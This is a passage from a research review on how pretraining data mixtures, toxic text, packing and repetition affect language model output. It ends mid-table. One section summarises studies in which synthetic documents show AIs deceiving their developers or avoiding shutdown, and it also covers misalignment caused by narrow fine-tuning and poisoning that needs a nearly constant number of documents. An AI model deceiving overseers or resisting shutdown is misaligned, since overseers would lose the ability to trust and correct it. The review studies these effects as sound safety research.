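Tokenizers offer a way to estimate a mixture without generating any text. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use the order in which a tokenizer merged pieces of text to build its vocabulary. Each merge joined the pair of neighbouring tokens that was most frequent at that point, so it gives a clue about the mixture. If cᵢ(p) is how often a pair p occurs in a fixed amount of text from category i, and the tokenizer merged the pair m at some step, then

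Σᵢ aᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σᵢ aᵢ cᵢ(p) for every other pair p

where the counts take all earlier merges into account.

As another invented example, suppose "t" followed by "h" occurs 30 times per thousand characters in English and 10 times in code, while a semicolon followed by a line break occurs 0 times in English and 20 times in code. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, the English share, a, must satisfy 30a + 10(1 − a) ≥ 20(1 − a), so it is at least 25%. Thousands of merges narrow the range much further. Sample counts are never exact, so Hayase and colleagues allow small violations of these inequalities and use linear programming to find the shares that minimize the total violation.

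When researchers tested tokenizers they had trained themselves, their estimates of each data source's share were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages and just over 1 point for mixtures of five domains, such as books and web pages. Domains are harder to tell apart because they share most of their vocabulary.

The method's main weakness is that a tokenizer may be trained on different data from its model. Even a perfect estimate of the tokenizer's data would then be a poor basis for predicting the model's output. Meta reported that about 82% of the training data for the first LLaMA was web text and 4.5% was books, but Hayase and colleagues estimated 11.3% web and 23.1% books from its tokenizer. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture from the model. The method may also overestimate books, since it found at least 7% in every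 commercial tokenizer they studied. It estimated 15.4% for GPT-2, although OpenAI built WebText from links on Reddit, not from a collection of books.

### How close unprompted text is to training documents

In the SmolLM study by Davydov and colleagues, unprompted text was typically closer in meaning to the training data than new human writing was, though scores for the base models varied widely. This suggests that models don't usually match the proportions of broad domains in their corpus while writing text quite unlike anything in it.

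A close match in meaning is not evidence of copying. In another part of the study, a SmolLM2 base model answered a question by saying that swallowing chewing gum is not harmful. That answer scored 4.88, almost five times the typical score for human reference answers, presumably because many web pages make the same point.

Davydov and colleagues also read 50 unprompted texts from each SmolLM2 model and judged 8 from the larger base model and 7 from the smaller one to be incoherent. Removing these texts hardly changed the similarity results. Incoherent texts could matter more when estimating a mixture, because LLMSurgeon's fixed list of domains has no category for them. If 15% of a model's output were incoherent and the classifier put all of it in one domain, the estimate of that domain's share could be up to 15 percentage points too high.

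### Why broad domains say little about rare harm

LLMSurgeon's central assumption, called label shift, is that a model may write more or less of each domain than its corpus contains, but the text within each domain stays the same. Mansour and Heckel's result offers some support, since their classifier worked almost equally well on original and generated text. But rare content has little effect on average accuracy. If one text in a thousand were abusive, a model could omit all abuse and change the classifier's accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

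Broad domains have the same problem. Suppose that web pages make up 80% of a corpus and 0.1% of those pages are abusive. A model could match the corpus's share of every domain yet produce abusive pages three times as often as they appear in the corpus, or never. Its overlap score would be 100% either way, because abusive and non-abusive pages both count as web text. Giving abusive pages their own category would hardly help. They would make up 0.08% of the corpus, so omitting them would lower the score by only 0.08 points, far less than the errors for Stack Exchange and Wikipedia do.

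Luo and colleagues tested a toxic category by training GPT-2 on about 12 billion tokens and replacing 5%, 10% or 20% of them with text from RealToxicityPrompts. Their estimates of the toxic share were 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%, which rise in the right order but are each 2 to 3 points too high. Luo and colleagues tested no share below 5%, but an error of that size would be many times larger than the share of extremist text that Nikolaev and Mattheis found in Dolma, and about as large as the 2.1% of toxic pages that Mendu and colleagues found in C4.

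The added text was also unusually easy to learn and recognise. If the 100,000 sentences in RealToxicityPrompts average 25 tokens, filling 5% of the training data would require repeating each one about 240 times. The classifier could then have been detecting memorised, isolated sentences rather than toxicity, especially as only half of the sentences scored as toxic. Abuse in a real corpus is scattered across thousands of websites, and most of it appears once or a few times.

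*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) provides some direct evidence that models are less accurate on rare text. The researchers used the output of one GPT-2 model as the language, so they knew the true probability of every sentence. They trained other models on a million of these sentences, then compared the probabilities those models gave to new sentences with the true ones. The models gave most sentences too little probability. Some shortfall is unavoidable, because the average of log p̂(x) − log p(x) over sentences drawn from p can't be above zero, where p is the true probability and p̂ is the trained model's. But the shortfall was worse for rarer sentences, and the models gave too much probability to scrambled ones. More training data reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

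A sentence can be rare even when its subject is common. An elaborate description of a cake may be less probable than a common insult, even if the corpus contains far more text about baking than abusive text. A model that generates rare sentences too seldom might therefore write too few long extremist essays but still produce short insults at about the right rate.

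## Experiments that change how much of a content type the model sees

Researchers have varied the amount of toxic text and the amount of text about AI systems in models' training data. Both kinds of text clearly affected the models' behaviour. How the effect depends on the amount is much less clear, particularly at the low levels typical of real corpora.

### Further training on clean or toxic documents

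Training a model from scratch is expensive, so Gehman and colleagues trained an existing model, GPT-2, a little further. Before this training, the probability that at least one of 25 unprompted samples was toxic was 0.33. It fell to 0.09 after training on non-toxic documents and rose to 0.93 after training on toxic ones. The corresponding probabilities for a single sample are about 1.6%, 0.4% and 10%.

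The effect was smaller when the model had a prompt to continue. After non-toxic prompts, the probability was 0.48 for the original GPT-2, 0.23 for the copy trained on clean text and 0.77 for the copy trained on toxic text. After toxic prompts, the figures were 0.88, 0.59 and 0.96. For 327 of the 100,000 prompts, every model that Gehman and colleagues tested, including all the detoxified ones, wrote at least one text with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more.

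Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, varied the amount of clean text. They ranked a third of OpenWebText by toxicity score and trained GPT-2 further on either the least toxic 2% or the least toxic 5% of documents. They then tested it on the 1,225 prompts that had led all five models in the 2020 study to write highly toxic text. The original GPT-2 wrote toxic continuations 38.9% of the time, compared with 16.5% after training on the smaller set and 11.2% after training on the larger one. The larger set was slightly more toxic but two and a half times the size, so the amount of text probably mattered more than how clean it was.

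Both experiments put the new text at the end of training, where it may count for more than documents scattered through an ordinary corpus.

### Adding 4chan to the corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from scratch on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 points and trained two models at each level. Every model was trained on the same amount of C4, so a loss of clean text can't explain any difference between them. However, the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so the models with more 4chan text also trained for longer.

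They tested the models on 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen. ToxiGen is a set of machine-written statements, some toxic and some benign, about groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the continuations on a scale from 0 to 100. The models' output became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose to 20%.

Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful text. Another was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity, as it writes, away from a pattern associated with toxicity. They also trained models further on example conversations, and then on pairs of answers in which one was better (preference training). The table compares models trained on data with no 4chan text and with 10% 4chan text. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary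 web text, which rises if a treatment damages the model's general ability.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
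| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts, but it was less toxic whenever both models received the same treatment. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose at higher levels.

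The 4chan model's advantage under steering partly reflects the greater damage that the same setting does to it. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model lead to similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 versus 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 versus 13.3). The result for preference training is more convincing, because the losses are almost equal and the 4chan model is much less toxic on both sets.

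### Why toxic text might make toxicity easier to remove

Li and colleagues' explanation assumes that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is anything the model tracks, such as a subject or a tone, and researchers often represent it as a direction in the model's internal activity. With more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so steering away from toxicity also disturbs any feature whose direction overlaps with the toxicity direction.

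They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where each v is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the feature is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

To see how entanglement depends on training data, they built a tiny transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with a four-dimensional internal state. Its training data came from three random processes, each of which could produce four different sequences, so there were twelve features to store. With N directions in M dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least

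√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

which is about 0.43 here. In practice, the ordinary features had an entanglement of around 0.8. Li and colleagues made one process rarer than the other two, and its features were more entangled than the rest. As they added data from that process, the entanglement of its features fell sharply towards the level of the others. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text might store toxicity in a direction that it also uses for unrelated things.

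The evidence from OLMo-1B itself is indirect. Li and colleagues trained probes (simple classifiers) to recognise toxic statements from the activity of each of the model's attention heads, the parts that carry information between tokens. The probes were about 0.9 percentage points more accurate on average for the model trained on 25% 4chan text than for the one trained on clean data, and more heads reached high accuracy. This suggests that the model trained on 4chan text represents toxicity more clearly, but a probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much toxicity overlaps with other features.

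The losses in the table also fit the explanation poorly. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model, but it should damage the 4chan model less if toxicity is less entangled there. This may be because the same steering setting shifts the 4chan model's activity further.

Toxic text can also help detoxify a model in a simpler way. Park and Rudzicz trained a second copy of GPT-2 on toxic documents, then lowered the main model's probability for any token to which the toxic copy gave a higher probability. This reduced the share of continuations that were toxic from 38.9% to 29.5% for the original GPT-2, and from 11.2% to as little as 5.8% for a copy already trained on clean text.

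### From 4chan to ordinary corpora

The 4chan experiment is good evidence that toxic text in pretraining makes a base model's continuations more toxic. It is less useful for predicting what a model writes unprompted, because Li and colleagues tested only continuations of prompts. Many of those prompts were toxic, which is presumably why even the model trained without 4chan text scored 41 on ToxiGen.

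The share of documents that come from 4chan is also uncertain. Suppose C4 pages average 500 tokens and 4chan posts average 50 (both figures are invented), and each post counts as a document. If posts made up 10% of the tokens, they would make up about 53% of the documents, so by the mixture argument over half of the samples from the start token would be 4chan posts. If a whole thread counts as one document, the share would be far lower.

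Li and colleagues use two sharply contrasting sources, treating C4 as clean and 4chan as toxic, but Mendu and colleagues labelled 2.1% of C4 pages toxic, and many 4chan posts must be harmless. Forum posts also differ from web pages in length, slang and layout, so a model could learn to treat them as a separate type of document and write abuse mainly when a text looks like a forum. In most web corpora, abuse is scattered across ordinary sites, which could make it harder for a model to keep separate.

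The models were also small, and were trained on about 20 billion tokens, while current models are trained on trillions. No one seems to have replicated this at a larger scale yet.

### Text about AI systems

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models learn how an AI should behave from what people write about AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. The models differed only in what their training data contained about AI systems.

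Tice and colleagues trained one model on unfiltered text. For another, they used a list of terms to filter out 9.3% of the web text and 7.9% of the midtraining text, and replaced the missing documents with repeats of others. The filter was deliberately broad. For example, it removed any document that mentioned OpenAI, or that used the word "robot" along with a word such as "dangerous". They trained the remaining models on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a serious choice. In one set of these documents the AI takes the misaligned option, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown, and in the other it behaves well.

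When the researchers added the synthetic documents throughout training, the documents made up about 1% of the text, or about 5.5 billion tokens. In other versions, they added only 500 million tokens, either during midtraining or during an extra billion tokens of training at the end.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. Of these, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts and had matching synthetic documents, while 1,503 came from a textbook and had none. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column is for models that had the same assistant training and a prompt describing them as helpful, honest and harmless.

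| Text about AI systems | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After assistant training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 42 |
| Misaligned AI, at the end | 74 | 68 | 43 |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 14 |
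| Aligned AI, at the end | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The unfiltered base model chose the aligned option only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Filtering raised that rate, and training on documents about well-behaved AIs raised it much more. The improvement extended to the textbook questions, so the model hadn't simply memorised answers.

The content had to be fairly close to the test, however. During midtraining, Tice and colleagues also tried adding about 880 million tokens of fiction with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but this worked much less well. They suggest that most of the text in stories is plot and scenery, and that models may generalise poorly from everyday kindness to high-stakes decisions.

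More text didn't always have a larger effect. Adding misaligned documents throughout training used about eleven times as many tokens as adding them only in midtraining, but led to fewer misaligned choices. After assistant training, the model that had seen them throughout was less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues have no firm explanation for either result, but they compare the second with Li and colleagues' finding that early exposure to bad text makes bad behaviour easier to train away. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so chance differences between training runs may also have contributed.

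Even the best-behaved models were easy to corrupt through fine-tuning, which here means brief training on a narrow set of examples. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four of them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations for extreme sports. All four began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and no choice of pretraining data gave consistent protection. Fine-tuning on ordinary coding and multiple-choice questions did not have this effect.

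These results measure answers to prompts, not unprompted text. Every question to the base models began by telling the model that it was an artificial intelligence, and the answer was a single letter. Documents in which an AI faces such a choice are rare on the web, so synthetic ones could be the main influence on the answers even though they made up only 1% of the corpus. By the mixture argument, about 1% of samples generated from the start token should resemble the synthetic documents, if those documents are of average length. The fall from 45% to 9% on the test is therefore compatible with hardly any change in what the model writes unprompted.

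### Larger models and later training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an attempt to repeat the result on a model the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, another on the same amount of misaligned ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

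On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations and multi-step tasks, the copy trained on documents about aligned AIs and the copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs did not differ consistently. On one benchmark, the copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs behaved better. The documents seem to have had the most effect in situations that resembled them.

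In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of synthetic text from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, in models of up to 110 billion parameters. The text described an invented world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading ships. The dispatchers follow a charter of fair rules in one version and minimise costs in the other. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to do the task, using examples in which both approaches gave the same answer.

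When the two approaches conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after training on 190 million tokens about it. But the figure fell to 13% when 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples favoured low costs. Across models, changing the fine-tuning examples had more effect than even large changes in the amount of synthetic text. Synthetic text had no effect on a model with 4 billion parameters at any amount tested, up to 50 million tokens.

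The order of pretraining data can matter even when its effect isn't visible at first. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a partly trained OLMo-2-1B on a final 500 million tokens of pretraining data, using a different source for each copy. One source was web text, and another was harmful requests together with unsafe draft answers and criticism of them. After identical assistant training, these two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 32 percentage points in the copy trained on web text and by 24 in the copy trained on safety text. The safety text reduced the drop only if it came last, and this benefit almost disappeared when the text amounted to a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training data.

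These tests don't directly measure what a base model writes unprompted. But if timing matters as much for unprompted writing, a content type's share of the whole corpus isn't enough to predict how often a model will produce it.

### Whether output rises in proportion to prevalence

For unprompted text, the mixture argument predicts a straight line, so doubling the share of toxic documents should double the share of toxic samples. With a prompt, it predicts a curve. If an opening is L times as likely in toxic documents as in others, and toxic documents make up a share a of the corpus, their share after that opening is

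aL / (aL + 1 − a)

With L = 10, a corpus with 1% toxic documents gives 9% toxic continuations, 2% gives 17%, 10% gives 53% and 20% gives 71%. Doubling the share of toxic documents from 1% to 2% nearly doubles the rate of toxic continuations, but doubling it from 10% to 20% raises the rate by only about a third. Prompted tests can therefore show a large effect that levels off as the toxic share grows, even in a model that fits its corpus perfectly.

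Luo and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2 comes closest to testing whether a content type's share of the output rises in a straight line with its share of the training data. When they raised the toxic share of the training data from 5% to 20%, their estimate of the toxic share of the output rose by 14.8 points, almost exactly as much. The estimates were all somewhat too high, perhaps because some harmless text was counted as toxic. The result may not carry over to real corpora, where abuse is much less repetitive.

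Gehman and colleagues' results allow a rougher check. The copy of GPT-2 trained further on toxic documents produced toxic samples 10% of the time, and the copy trained further on clean documents did so 0.4% of the time. If the first rate applied to the 4.3% of WebText documents that are toxic and the second to the rest, the original GPT-2 should have produced toxic samples about 0.8% of the time, but its rate was 1.6%. Some of the gap may come from documents that score just below the threshold for toxicity, which probably contain more abuse than the clean training set did. The further training was also short, so the two copies may not have matched their new data closely.

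Other experiments give little reason to expect one simple rule. In the fine-tuning experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a planted habit was sometimes stronger when the planted examples were diluted with clean ones. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a small artificial system in which changing the share of one kind of pretraining data barely affected how widely misbehaviour spread from easy tasks. For a hard task, the change nearly doubled a measure of the spread, from about 0.20 to 0.37.

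Very rare text can affect a model when someone plants it on purpose. Souly and colleagues (2025, cited in Tice and colleagues) found that poisoning attacks need a nearly constant number of documents, so the share required shrinks as the corpus grows. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that planted text can make a model worse at predicting clean text, and that the damage grows with the planted text's share of the data. These attacks are a poor guide to the effects of abusive text that enters the data by accident, because nobody designed that text to have a particular effect.

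The training mixtures in these experiments mostly contain 5% to 25% toxic text. Real English web corpora contain about 2% to 4% by Mendu and colleagues' count, and far less of the most extreme material. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes an experiment at a realistic level, in which researchers removed the 3.39% of sentences in a small corpus that were toxic or hateful. The resulting model was significantly less biased, and removing the same number of harmless sentences didn't reduce bias as much. However, the researchers measured bias, not what the model wrote unprompted.

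None of these experiments trained models at several toxic shares below 5% and then sampled from the start token. Testing ten shares with three models each would cost about $10,000 at the scale Li and colleagues used. Each of their models took at most 192 GPU-hours, or roughly $340 at the $1.75 an hour that Tice and colleagues assume. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* treats full sweeps of pretraining mixtures as far too expensive for real language models. That is true of the largest models, and even Tice and colleagues' models cost about $35,000 each.

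Such a study would also need about 86,000 samples from each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between toxicity rates of 0.5% and 0.6%. Researchers would have to train several models on each mixture, because two models trained on the same mixture may differ by that much.

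## How document structure affects repetition and changes of subject

Two models trained on the same documents could still write differently. Developers decide how to clean each page and, because models train on sequences of fixed length, where to cut it and which pages to put next to it. The mixture argument covers only how much of each kind of text a corpus contains, so it can't be used to predict the effects of most of these choices.

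### From web pages to training sequences

The code of a web page usually includes menus, advertisements, links and a footer as well as an article. Extraction software tries to keep only the article, but any other text it fails to remove becomes part of the document. Developers then turn each document into tokens, add a separator token at the end, join the documents in random order into one long stream, and cut the stream into sequences of equal length. This form of document packing avoids filling short sequences with blank tokens, but it cuts many documents in two. If sequences are L tokens long, a shorter document of l tokens has roughly an l/L chance of being cut. For a 500-token page, that is about 24% with 2,048-token sequences and 6% with 8,192-token ones.

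A model predicts each token from earlier tokens in the same sequence, using a mechanism called attention. A mask determines which of those earlier tokens the model can use. For example, a sequence might contain two short pages, "Rinse the rice." and "The museum opens at ten." The table shows what the model can use under each of the two common masks.

| Token to predict | Attention across documents | Attention within documents |
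|---|---|---|
| rice | Rinse the | Rinse the |
| The | Rinse the rice. (separator) | nothing |
| opens | Rinse the rice. (separator) The museum | The museum |
| ten | Rinse the rice. (separator) The museum opens at | The museum opens at |

The second row affects whether researchers can use the separator as a start token for unprompted generation. They can when attention crosses document boundaries, because the model learns what comes after a separator. When attention stays within each document, the model may never have predicted anything from a separator. Researchers then have no reason to expect samples begun with the separator to match the corpus, unless the developer also puts a token at the start of each document.

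### Attention across unrelated documents

When documents are in random order, a rice recipe doesn't help predict a museum's opening hours. A perfect model would learn to ignore everything before the separator, so the choice of attention mask wouldn't affect what it wrote within a document. Real models don't learn to ignore the earlier text completely.

In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens from SlimPajama, using the same documents in different arrangements. The table gives the models' perplexity (lower is better) on new documents.

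| Arrangement | All sources, 2,048 tokens | All sources, 8,192 tokens | GitHub code, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 9.17 | 9.07 | 7.50 |
| Documents from one source | 8.83 | 8.85 | 7.01 |
| Documents with similar wording | 8.55 | 8.29 | 5.46 |
| Attention within documents only | 8.41 | 8.08 | 5.01 |

Keeping attention within documents gave the best average at both lengths, and training took only 4% longer. The comparison somewhat favours this mask, because the test presented each document alone, which is how that model was trained.

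Zhao and colleagues also placed two unrelated documents in one sequence, with a separator between them, and measured where attention went. In models trained with attention across documents, 45% to 52% of attention still went to the first document at the 256th token of the second. The first document was also 256 tokens long, so evenly spread attention would have put about 50% there. These models had apparently learned little about ignoring text before a separator. However, attention is an imperfect measure of influence, since language models often direct a lot of it to the first token of a sequence, whatever that token is.

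### What cutting documents does

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a toy example in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* to explain why training on truncated documents could be harmful. The first token of each sequence is 0 or 1 at random, and every later token copies it with probability p. If p is 0.9, a model trained on whole sequences learns to give a repeat of the first token a probability of 0.9.

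Suppose another model trains on sequences with the first token removed. It learns only how the later tokens relate to one another. Two of these match if both are copies of the missing token or neither is, which has probability p² + (1 − p)², or 0.82. When this model is given a complete sequence, it treats the first token like any other and predicts a repeat with probability 0.82 instead of 0.9. Its loss on the second token is about 8% higher, and more training data wouldn't help. The gap narrows as the model sees more of the sequence.

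By analogy, a model trained on many document fragments may give too little weight to the sentence that sets a document's subject, even when that sentence is in its context.

Ding and colleagues propose Best-fit Packing, which cuts only documents that are longer than one sequence. It sorts the resulting pieces from longest to shortest and puts each one into the fullest sequence that still has room. For example, with documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and sequences of 8, ordinary packing cuts three of the five documents. Best-fit Packing cuts only the longest, into pieces of 8 and 6, and fills the sequences with 8, 7, 6 + 2 and 5 + 3 tokens. Both methods need four sequences. On a real web corpus with 2,048-token sequences, Best-fit Packing needed only 0.0024% more sequences than ordinary packing.

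They trained 13-billion-parameter models on web text with each method. Their version of Best-fit Packing also keeps attention within documents, so they trained a third model to separate the effect of packing from that of restricting attention. Higher scores are better on every measure except perplexity.

| Measure | Ordinary packing, attention across documents | Ordinary packing, attention within documents | Best-fit Packing, attention within documents |
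|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9.64 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Reading comprehension | 46.7 | 47.9 | 48.9 |
| Inference between sentences | 49.3 | 50.4 | 52.3 |
| Following the context | 40.6 | 42.4 | 46.3 |
| Summarisation | 12.2 | 11.8 | 13.1 |
| Common sense | 64.4 | 64.8 | 64.8 |

The whole improvement in perplexity came from the mask. Avoiding cuts accounted for 3.9 points of the 5.7-point gain in following the context, which was tested with prompts that contradict what the model has learned or the wording it has memorised. A change in training can therefore make a model follow its context more closely without improving its perplexity.

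The clearest result on generated text comes from computer code. When a cut separates a variable's definition from the lines that use it, the second sequence contains an undefined name. Ding and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on code and counted generated programs with undefined names. Best-fit Packing lowered the rate from 5.1% to 2.4% on one benchmark and from 9.5% to 4.0% on another. They did not train the intermediate model for code, so the mask may explain part of the drop.

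Ding and colleagues also asked the models to summarise news articles in three sentences. With 2,048-token sequences, the model trained with ordinary packing wrote 4.9 sentences on average, compared with 3.1 for the model trained with Best-fit Packing. With 8,192-token sequences, which cut fewer documents, the averages were 3.7 and 3.2. The researchers describe the longer summaries as rambling, but length alone doesn't show that a summary strayed from its subject.

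A fragment of prose can refer to someone it never names. For example, part of a biography may begin with "He previously served as a U.S. senator" and never give the senator's name. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, tried to fix this by adding the title of the Wikipedia article to each of its sentences. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model further on Wikipedia with and without the titles, then had it continue factual statements. After training without titles, 52.5% of the names in its output did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article, almost the same as before the extra training. Adding titles lowered this to 34.4%. A missing name can indicate either a false statement or a change of subject, so the figures partly reflect how often the model changed subject. The titles may also have helped the model learn facts,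 whether or not fragments were the original problem.

### Putting related documents together

If unrelated documents in the same training sequence are a distraction, another solution is to group related ones. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) did this with 235 million web documents in *In-Context Pretraining*. They computed an embedding of each document and found its ten nearest neighbours. They then put the documents in order, using each one once and following it with its most similar unused neighbour wherever possible, and cut the result into sequences of 8,192 tokens.

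Shi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, trained with related documents next to each other, scored 43.2 on reading comprehension, compared with 37.6 for a model trained on the same documents in random order. It also did better when the context contradicted what it had learned, scoring 45.8 against 39.6 on one test. But both models allowed attention across documents, so we can't tell from these results whether grouping related documents works better than masking attention between documents. In Zhao and colleagues' perplexity tests, masking did better on average.

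An experiment by Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, suggests that the best attention mask depends on which documents are next to each other. They trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens of web text, repeated many times. They also had a larger model rewrite each page several times in the style of an encyclopedia. They either shuffled the rewrites or joined all the versions of a page into one "megadoc", usually with the original last.

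With real pages alone, restricting attention to within each document lowered the loss. With shuffled rewrites, this restriction made no clear difference. Megadocs with attention across documents had lower loss than shuffled rewrites with or without the restriction. Kim and colleagues report that attention across documents also helped a lot with some naturally related text, such as groups of news stories, but only when training repeated the data. The models were small, and these comparisons measured only loss.

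Related documents placed next to each other in training data can be too similar. When Shi and colleagues left near-duplicate pages in their corpus, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's perplexity on Wikipedia was 8.3, compared with 7.3 when they removed the duplicates. They suggest that the model had learned simply to copy from the previous document. Such copying could also make a model repeat itself when it writes unprompted, but they didn't test this.

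Putting too many related documents in a sequence can also make recall worse. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) trained assistant models further on groups of related Wikipedia articles, then asked them to recall the articles. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model recalled an article's title correctly, it got the content wrong 31% of the time after training with one article per sequence, 14% with two and 44% with ten. On a second set of articles, even ten per sequence gave fewer errors than one. Prato and colleagues trained each model until its loss stopped falling, which took several times as many documents for some of the larger groups, so the amount of training may also have affected the results.

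### Separators and changes of subject

A model trained on packed documents can change the subject by finishing one document and starting another. Kim and colleagues' web pages averaged 1,243 tokens. A model whose documents had the same average length would start a new one about three times in 4,096 tokens. If the corpus has separators, the model writes one between documents, and the program generating the text can stop there. If the program continues past the separators, or the corpus has none, the output will read like one text that keeps switching subject.

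Without separators in its training data, a perfect model would therefore change documents no more often, but a program would lack the signal it needs to stop before the next document begins. A real model would also have more trouble telling where one page ends. Liu and colleagues' instruction to label samples that mixed several documents as incoherent suggests that they expected such output from released base models.

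Packing could also cause drift within a document. If the text a few thousand tokens back usually belongs to another document, the model may learn to give distant text little weight, even when it is continuing a single long article. Zhao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They gave models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer to a question. When that passage was near the beginning or middle, models trained on related documents packed together, or with attention limited to each document, tended to do better than models trained on less closely related documents packed together.

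These experiments on packing measured loss, benchmark scores, errors in recall or code, and the length of summaries. None counted how often freely generated text changes subject, so a link between packing and changes of subject is still an inference. A direct test would be to train models on the same documents with and without separators, and with each mask, then draw long samples from every model and measure how often the subject changes. Each model would need a start token it had learned to use. Models the size of Zhao and colleagues' would probably be large enough.

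### Page templates

A recipe page may contain a car insurance advertisement that the extraction software failed to remove. The recipe and the advertisement then belong to the same document, with no separator between them, so both masks let the model use one to predict the other. A model can learn this change of subject however carefully the developer packs the documents, unless better extraction removes the advertisement first.

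Menus and footers are easy to learn because a site repeats them on every page. A question on a homework site may appear on only one page, but the lines showing who asked it and when follow the same pattern across the site. A model that starts such a template is likely to continue it, especially at a low sampling temperature.

This probably helps to explain the homework-site page that researchers at the University of New Mexico got from Ministral. The published output consists entirely of page template and gives no causes of World War I. The researchers ran each prompt only three times, at a temperature of 0.1, so we can't tell from this example how often this happens. Mansour and Heckel's results on dataset fingerprints are broader evidence that models learn page layout.

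### Repetition in the data and in the output

Templates are one source of repetition in a corpus, but ordinary prose repeats itself too. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, tested whether repetition in training text leads to repetition in what a model writes. Their main measure is the share of word pairs in a text that are repeats:

1 − (number of different pairs) / (total number of pairs)

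"The army and the army" has four pairs, of which three are different, so it scores 25%.

They sorted the passages in each of five datasets by this score, split each dataset into six equal parts, and trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on each part. Within every dataset, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. This is only a correlation, because repetitive passages also differ from others in other ways. Legal documents full of stock phrases, for example, also have a distinctive subject and style.

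In a second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the training text the same but limited which words the model could attend to. Whenever a word pair occurred more than once in a passage, they hid all its occurrences from attention with a probability of 60%. The model still had to predict the hidden words, but it could not use an earlier occurrence to do so. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen words. The table gives the percentage of repeated pairs in human text and in text from each model.

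| Dataset | Human text | Ordinary training | Random words hidden | Repeated words hidden |
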